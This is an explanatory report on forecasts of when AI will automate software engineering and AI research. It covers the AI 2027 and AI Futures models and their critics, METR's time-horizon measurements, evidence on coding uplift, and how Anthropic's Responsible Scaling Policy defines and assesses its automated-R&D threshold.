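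An AI that does well on RE-Bench could still be a poor engineer at an AI company, so the forecasters listed what else it would need to learn. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
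| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Adding up the medians gives about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The model turned these into fewer calendar months by assuming that progress would accelerate. Its median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

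All three then adjusted for things outside the model, such as politics and the wider economy, and arrived at medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033. The year in the scenario's title was the *mode*, the single most likely year, rather than any of these medians. The mode can come well before the median when a forecast includes a long tail of later dates.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about long tasks, but its date is later because of the other gaps, especially work without clear feedback. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that developers train AI using ratings or automatic tests. If a project takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to find out whether an AI's attempt was good, which would slow training.

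FutureSearch also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task from the 500-line jobs on RE-Bench, and might need new training data. It expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas the other forecasters relied on a trend of about fiftyfold. Schwarz adds that even if humans set the research priorities, thousands of agents asked to speed up one program would still have to plan which approach to try first, how to divide the work and how to combine the results.

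These are good reasons to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into engineering, and Lifland shared some of the doubt. He wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its practical effects had been smaller than he expected. But no one had much data on the size of the gaps, so FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months for work without feedback and Lifland's estimate of six months are both judgements.

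### What the superexponential curve assumes

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. Its most damaging criticism was of the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever its starting value. Another critic changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, though its median moved to 2035.

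The physicist also objected that the forecasters had set the 10% figure without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty. Many other curves would fit the few data points about as well and give different dates.

The forecasters conceded several errors, paid the physicist a $500 reward and dropped one of their arguments for faster growth. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but disagreed that the forecast should rely only on trends that past data could confirm, because that would leave out factors they thought important, such as AI's help with AI research. They said that even without the superexponential curve, their model gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

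That reply is a reasonable defence of using judgement. It also means that readers should treat the dates as the opinions of a few well-informed people who use a model to keep their opinions consistent. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 when he used time horizons, and from December 2028 to March 2030 when he used RE-Bench. The forecasters later found a coding mistake in the original version that had made its median about nine months too early.

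### The automated coder

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which introduced a new milestone, the *automated coder*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI to build software.

This removes the arbitrary numbers. The agents no longer have to be 30 times as numerous or 30 times as fast, and the company can use any amount of computing power. It also replaces a test of separate tasks with a comparison of two whole workforces, much as Cotra's parity threshold depends on what would happen to output without the humans. An AI that is worse than the engineers at some tasks could still pass if it makes up for this at others.

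The automated coder should therefore arrive somewhat earlier than the superhuman coder, but the new forecast dates were later. Lifland's overall median moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The delay would probably have looked longer if the milestone had stayed the same.

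The next update, in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Coding agents were also selling well. AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

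Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of what the definition requires. In December he thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability. In April he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's figure in the December model was 125 years, about forty times Kokotajlo's December figure, although they had agreed on the exact wording of the definition.

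In comments on the December model, one reader argued that 125 years was far too long. The reader reasoned that a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does only ten years of it, so an AI that can reliably do ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Another reader replied that some tasks may be impossible for people no matter how long they work, just as many human tasks are impossible for field mice, and that an AI able to do them would in effect have an infinite time horizon. Both points are plausible, and they suggest that hours of human work are a poor measure of AI ability once it goes well beyond what one person can do.

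### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, the group whose time-horizon tests the AI Futures Model used, published an alternative to that model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to determine this number precisely.

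His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It calculates research output as

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

where *L* is the amount of human labour, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so with 99% of tasks automated they have 100 times as much labour for each one that remains. Better research makes software more efficient, which raises *f* and speeds up research again.

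Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026. He also guessed that going from 50% to 73% automation would require between 4.5 and 67 times as much computing power for an AI model, counting better software as extra power. Most of his simulations reached 99% automation around 2032.

Kwa made several assumptions that should push his forecast later, including that AI never automates every task. He also described the parameters as educated guesses and said he had spent only about 15 hours on the work. The result is still useful because it doesn't depend on the superexponential curve, and it suggests that AI could transform research in the early 2030s even if the more dramatic assumptions are wrong. Kwa thought any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

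### From faster engineers to no engineers

The AI Futures Project came to accept part of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

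In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives spring 2028. The required uplift is 32 in the full model, but using that figure adds less than four months.

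The present level of uplift matters more. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 in August 2026 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029.

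The three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same people had chosen the numbers for all three and admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, lower than the 70% his model produced. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

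A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post asked how a speed-up translates into a willingness to fire every programmer. An engineer who works 20 times faster with AI may still do a small part of the job that AI can't do at all, and without the engineer, output could fall to zero.

The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks, because its curve for the share AI automates heads towards 105% by default. METR's model never lets the share reach 100%, and it treats people's tasks as essential, so if *L* is zero, research output is zero too, even with 99% automation. Taken literally, the automated coder would never arrive in METR's model, although most of its simulations have research output rising by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Whether an AI meets the definition depends on whether a company could do without its last few engineers, and uplift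 data can't show that.

### Whether anyone could observe the milestone

A company's actions are unlikely to reveal that it has an automated coder. Suppose a company produces 400 units of software using both engineers and AI, but would produce 100 with engineers alone and 120 with AI alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone. But it would keep the engineers, because laying them off would cut output by 70%. Mass layoffs would also be poor evidence of an automated coder, since a company short of money might dismiss engineers whose work AI couldn't replace.

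A company could instead give matched projects to a team of engineers without AI and to AI agents without engineers, then compare the results after several months. The trial would have to be long enough for problems with maintenance and planning to appear. Engineers who have relied on AI for years may also have become slow without it, which would make the AI look better even if it hadn't improved.

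METR suggests ways to estimate how much of the work AI has automated, such as running randomised trials of uplift, judging transcripts of real coding sessions, and giving older models the tasks people now give to newer ones. Repeating these measurements would help forecasters, but it wouldn't show whether AI could do the work alone.

The superhuman coder is easier to test, although its numbers are arbitrary. An AI company could pick a sample of its coding tasks, time its best engineer and the agents on each, and calculate how many agents it could run on 5% of its computing power. The test would be expensive for tasks that take the engineer months, but an outside auditor could check it. The automated coder describes a turning point more naturally, but it is much less suitable for a contract or a bet.

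### The move to AI researchers

By November 2026 the forecasters had shifted their attention to a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone includes choosing what to investigate, which people still do under the definition of the superhuman coder.

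All of them now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median estimate was about 2030.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
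| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The main reason was a METR report based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%.

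Forecasters track coding because automating it could speed up AI research. If the estimate is right, that speedup began before anyone had established that an automated coder existed. Research can speed up gradually while a company still needs its engineers, so a safety policy that takes effect only once an automated coder exists could start too late.

The evidence is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

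Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside AI companies shows slower progress. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. This doesn't directly contradict the report on Anthropic, which concerns another company and measures the pace of progress instead of the length of tasks. But METR measured that pace using scores on well-specified tests, which Naam says leave out the messiness of real work.

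## Software engineering since 2025: what task parity has meant for the job

AI has probably come closer to task parity in software engineering than in any other large occupation. The job is therefore a good test of whether an employer can replace workers once AI matches them at their tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Engineers still direct and review this work, and the 80% figure doesn't show how many of them Anthropic could do without.

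### How METR computes a time horizon

Many claims that AI matches software engineers rely on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

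*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

*P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half.

In early 2026 METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success and tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures imply a logistic success curve with a slope, β, of about two thirds. On that curve, an agent would have a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task and would reach 90% reliability only on tasks shorter than about 27 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

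On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task. An employer can learn which tasks to give the AI, but somebody still has to do the others.

The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, but they didn't know the projects. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work.

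### How far to trust the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure when the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. The horizon grows almost sevenfold a year on the larger set and less than fivefold on the old one, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference to any forecast.

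Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look easier than they are.

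A tenfold rise in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks two to 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The newest models are the hardest to measure because few of METR's tasks are difficult enough for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it calls its measurements above that level unreliable. Metavert also reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

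Estimates for later models are rougher. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd that puts the best available models at 30–40 hours, extrapolating from Anthropic's own index of AI ability. In November, METR published its update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's new tasks, which include much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

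### SWE-bench Verified and the junior engineer's assignment

SWE-bench is closer to an engineer's ordinary work. It gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Developers usually report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers checked for clarity and fairness. Anthropic says that in two years models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it, meaning that they score close to 100%.

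Matching engineers on SWE-bench is task parity only under a narrow definition of the job. Anthropic describes its staff progressing from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. SWE-bench tests the first kind of work, where someone else has already noticed the problem, described it and written the tests that check the fix. The bug reports and fixes are also public, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

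Good code has to pass its tests, but other engineers also have to be able to understand and extend it. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. At Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

### Large tasks that are easy to check

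Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that one number can't describe AI's ability at software engineering. In March, he estimated that AI already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He put this at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be about four times as long. On tasks chosen at random from the work inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

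The difference comes from whether AI can correct itself. An agent copying the behaviour of an existing program can write a large set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test exposes it. AI developers can also train the model on many similar tasks because the results are easy to check. An agent designing a system for users whose needs are unclear has no such tests, and Greenblatt found that AI often had poor judgement on this kind of work and didn't notice its mistakes.

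One reader replied that these projects may not be long tasks. A person with a few days could take one failing test, look at how the original program handles it, and make the repair. Hundreds of people could do this in turn without any of them understanding the whole project. On this view, task length should be measured by how long each person would need to work before handing over to the next, which might be a few days or a week for Greenblatt's examples. Under METR's rules, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, which supports the reply.

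A case from Anthropic fits this explanation well. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which comes to about a day and a quarter per fix at 250 working days a year. Each fix was therefore well within Claude's measured time horizon.

Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might be only a few days on the reader's definition, but replied that a short horizon would then matter more. An AI that can do a week's work and leave good notes for the next copy could speed up AI research a great deal if people can split it into week-long pieces. They agreed that AI does relatively well on work that splits easily. The reader also expected AI's work to have the weaknesses of work by a huge team of strangers, such as code that is hard to maintain and mistakes wherever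 there are no tests.

Being easy to check isn't enough if the task needs new ideas. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

But progress was much slower on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six models, starting from code that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. With a budget of up to $10,000 each, the two best models made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 per 1% speedup, so human work gave more speedup for the money once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300.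 Newer models may do better, but the comparison suggests that much of the 52-fold gain came from improvements that skilled people would also have found, given enough time.

### From more code to more software

Early evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers was discouraging. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. METR's follow-up found a small speed-up, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help tended not to take part.

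METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by giving everybody AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it measured only the advantage of one model over the other. A script's running time is also very easy to check.

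Outside experiments, AI has clearly increased the amount of code people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the firm didn't reverse a larger share of them, which is some evidence that AI didn't produce a large amount of bad code. But pull requests are a poor measure of output once managers have set a target for it, since a developer can split one change into two.

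MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. The rest of the work on a release could be a bottleneck. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other work took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36% of the work. Some of the extra code may also go into things nobody releases. At Anthropic, for example, people use Claude for exploratory tools and overdue cleanup that they would otherwise have skipped.

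Anthropic's own figures also get smaller as they come closer to measuring results. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By autumn, staff using the company's best unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet METR estimated that the company's overall progress had only about doubled in speed. Even if the staff are right about their own work, experiments still need computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

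### What the engineer still does

People now spend less effort writing code and more deciding what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to list the important decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change. The study left out sessions with no person involved, so it probably overstates people's share of the planning across all uses of Claude Code.

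Knowing how to program mattered little in these sessions. In those that produced code, people in software occupations achieved what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Knowing the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, novices at the task had a verified success rate of 15%, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

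This suggests another way AI could replace a software engineer. An accountant who understands the books may no longer need a programmer to write a script, even if the AI could not have worked out alone what the script should do. The forum proposal's definition of an automatable job would cover this, because it includes AI that lets someone with little training do a specialist's work in about the same time. But the evidence doesn't establish that programming has met that definition, because the study compared how often people succeeded at their own projects, and an accountant's script may be much simpler than an engineer's.

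Inside AI companies, the projects are harder and people step in often. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Agents did little high-level planning. People also have to check work that looks finished, because it may contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

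How well AI agents work alone varies widely by task, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users, which is plainly software engineering. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that, after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools, agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes. An estimate based on benchmarks would be 33 times as long. The corresponding figure for Google is nine minutes.

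### A gap that is closing

These limits have been shrinking quickly. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding problems reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rise is too large to dismiss, though the exact figure is less trustworthy because another copy of Claude judged the sessions.

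Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared the AI's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the AI's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. On METR's task of designing new tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

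Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, partly because judgement is harder to train for. Since it is still improving, it is more likely to be a delay than a permanent limit. AI is also doing more of the checking. Anthropic has an automated reviewer examine every proposed change to its code, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to keep human reviewers for now.

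OpenAI's researchers have given perhaps the most direct estimate of how close AI is to replacing the people it works with. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. To count as an automated coder, an AI would have to be worth more than all of a company's software engineers. The answers are hypothetical, and a team can put off a lot of maintenance and planning for three months, so the agents might be worth less over several years.

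## Company safety policies: from replacing one researcher to replacing the research staff

OpenAI's researchers were answering a hypothetical question when they valued their coding agents at 40% of their team. Several AI companies use a similar question in their safety policies, which require stricter precautions once AI can do enough of the company's own research. The companies usually call this threshold automated AI R&D (research and development).

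Anthropic has published the most about how it sets and applies its threshold. It added the threshold to its policy in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. The requirement has grown from replacing one junior researcher to replacing the whole research staff.

### An entry-level researcher

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy AI capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) has two thresholds for AI research. AI reaches the lower one when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reaches the higher one when a year of AI progress equals two years at the average pace from 2018 to early 2024.

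The lower threshold is an unusually concrete form of task parity because it specifies the employer and the job level, and excludes work that must be done in the office. Replacing even one junior researcher could be dangerous because AI can be copied. A company that can do this can run as many copies as its chips allow, though senior staff would still have to decide what the copies should work on.

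Once AI reached the lower threshold, Anthropic would need security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. It would also have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend and explaining how the company had made those risks acceptable. The higher threshold would require, at a minimum, protection against theft by governments.

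Testing whether AI can do somebody's whole job is hard, so Anthropic first tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model couldn't, Anthropic considered it safely below both thresholds. Once models could do such tasks, the test could no longer show that they were below the thresholds. By early 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Anthropic had to judge whether the model could do the whole job.

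### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate the necessary work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, so the company based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

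Eleven of the 16 people chose "unlikely", the lowest answer on the form, defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one never directly answered the question.

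Even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence, because an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although a 40% chance of reaching it within three months is a good reason to start preparing.

METR had several other objections to the survey:

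- The wording could have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and labelled the key table as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.
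- People may be bad at judging what AI does for their work, as METR had found in its 2025 trial with experienced developers.

METR also objected to two steps in the wider argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields because it assumed that AI would automate its own field first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it. More importantly, METR objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, which could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

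METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It was persuaded by its own testing and by the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Months of public use are sensible evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and will never have it for a model it keeps in-house.

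The review was also slow compared with the pace of new models. METR began on 6 March and delivered its findings on 27 April. On 7 April, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review doesn't cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. The review was published without redactions, but METR hopes to limit such rights to sensitive information in future.

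METR suggested that Anthropic survey more people in neutral language, let them give any percentage or at least offer them an answer such as "below 1%", and track earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research.

On 10 February, before the review began, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and relied on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

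### From one job to the pace of progress

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, version 3.1 added that a model could also reach the threshold by being able to replace people. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes this as the ability to substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

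| Version | In force from | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March 2025 | Lower: replace an entry-level researcher. Higher: two years' progress in one |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Two years' progress in one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of progress |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same two tests, with a fuller account of what counts as doubling |

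Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "competitive" as within a factor of five of the research staff's cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all of their work for up to $5 billion would pass this *substitution test*. The allowance is reasonable because AI prices fall quickly. If they fall tenfold each year, as FutureSearch estimates, AI that costs five times as much as people would match their cost in about eight months.

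The substitution test is still very demanding because it covers the most senior researchers and their judgement about what is worth investigating. AI that did 99% of the research work would fail if the company still needed people for the last 1%. The *doubling test* instead covers the case METR described, in which progress accelerates while people remain in charge.

AI can pass the doubling test only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. Anthropic takes the previous rate to be the pace it would have expected or the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research rather than from more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

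### Why 9-fold becomes 81-fold

Anthropic measures progress as growth in *effective* computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. In its example, a company uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years of this growth in one. Because the growth compounds, that is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

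Version 2.2 used the same reasoning with larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training contributed threefold. These multiply to about 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate means two years of growth in one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, and this doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. Computing power still grows 3-fold, because researchers don't build data centres. Total progress is then 3 × 9, or 27-fold a year, which is one and a half times the old rate. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold a year, three times their old rate.

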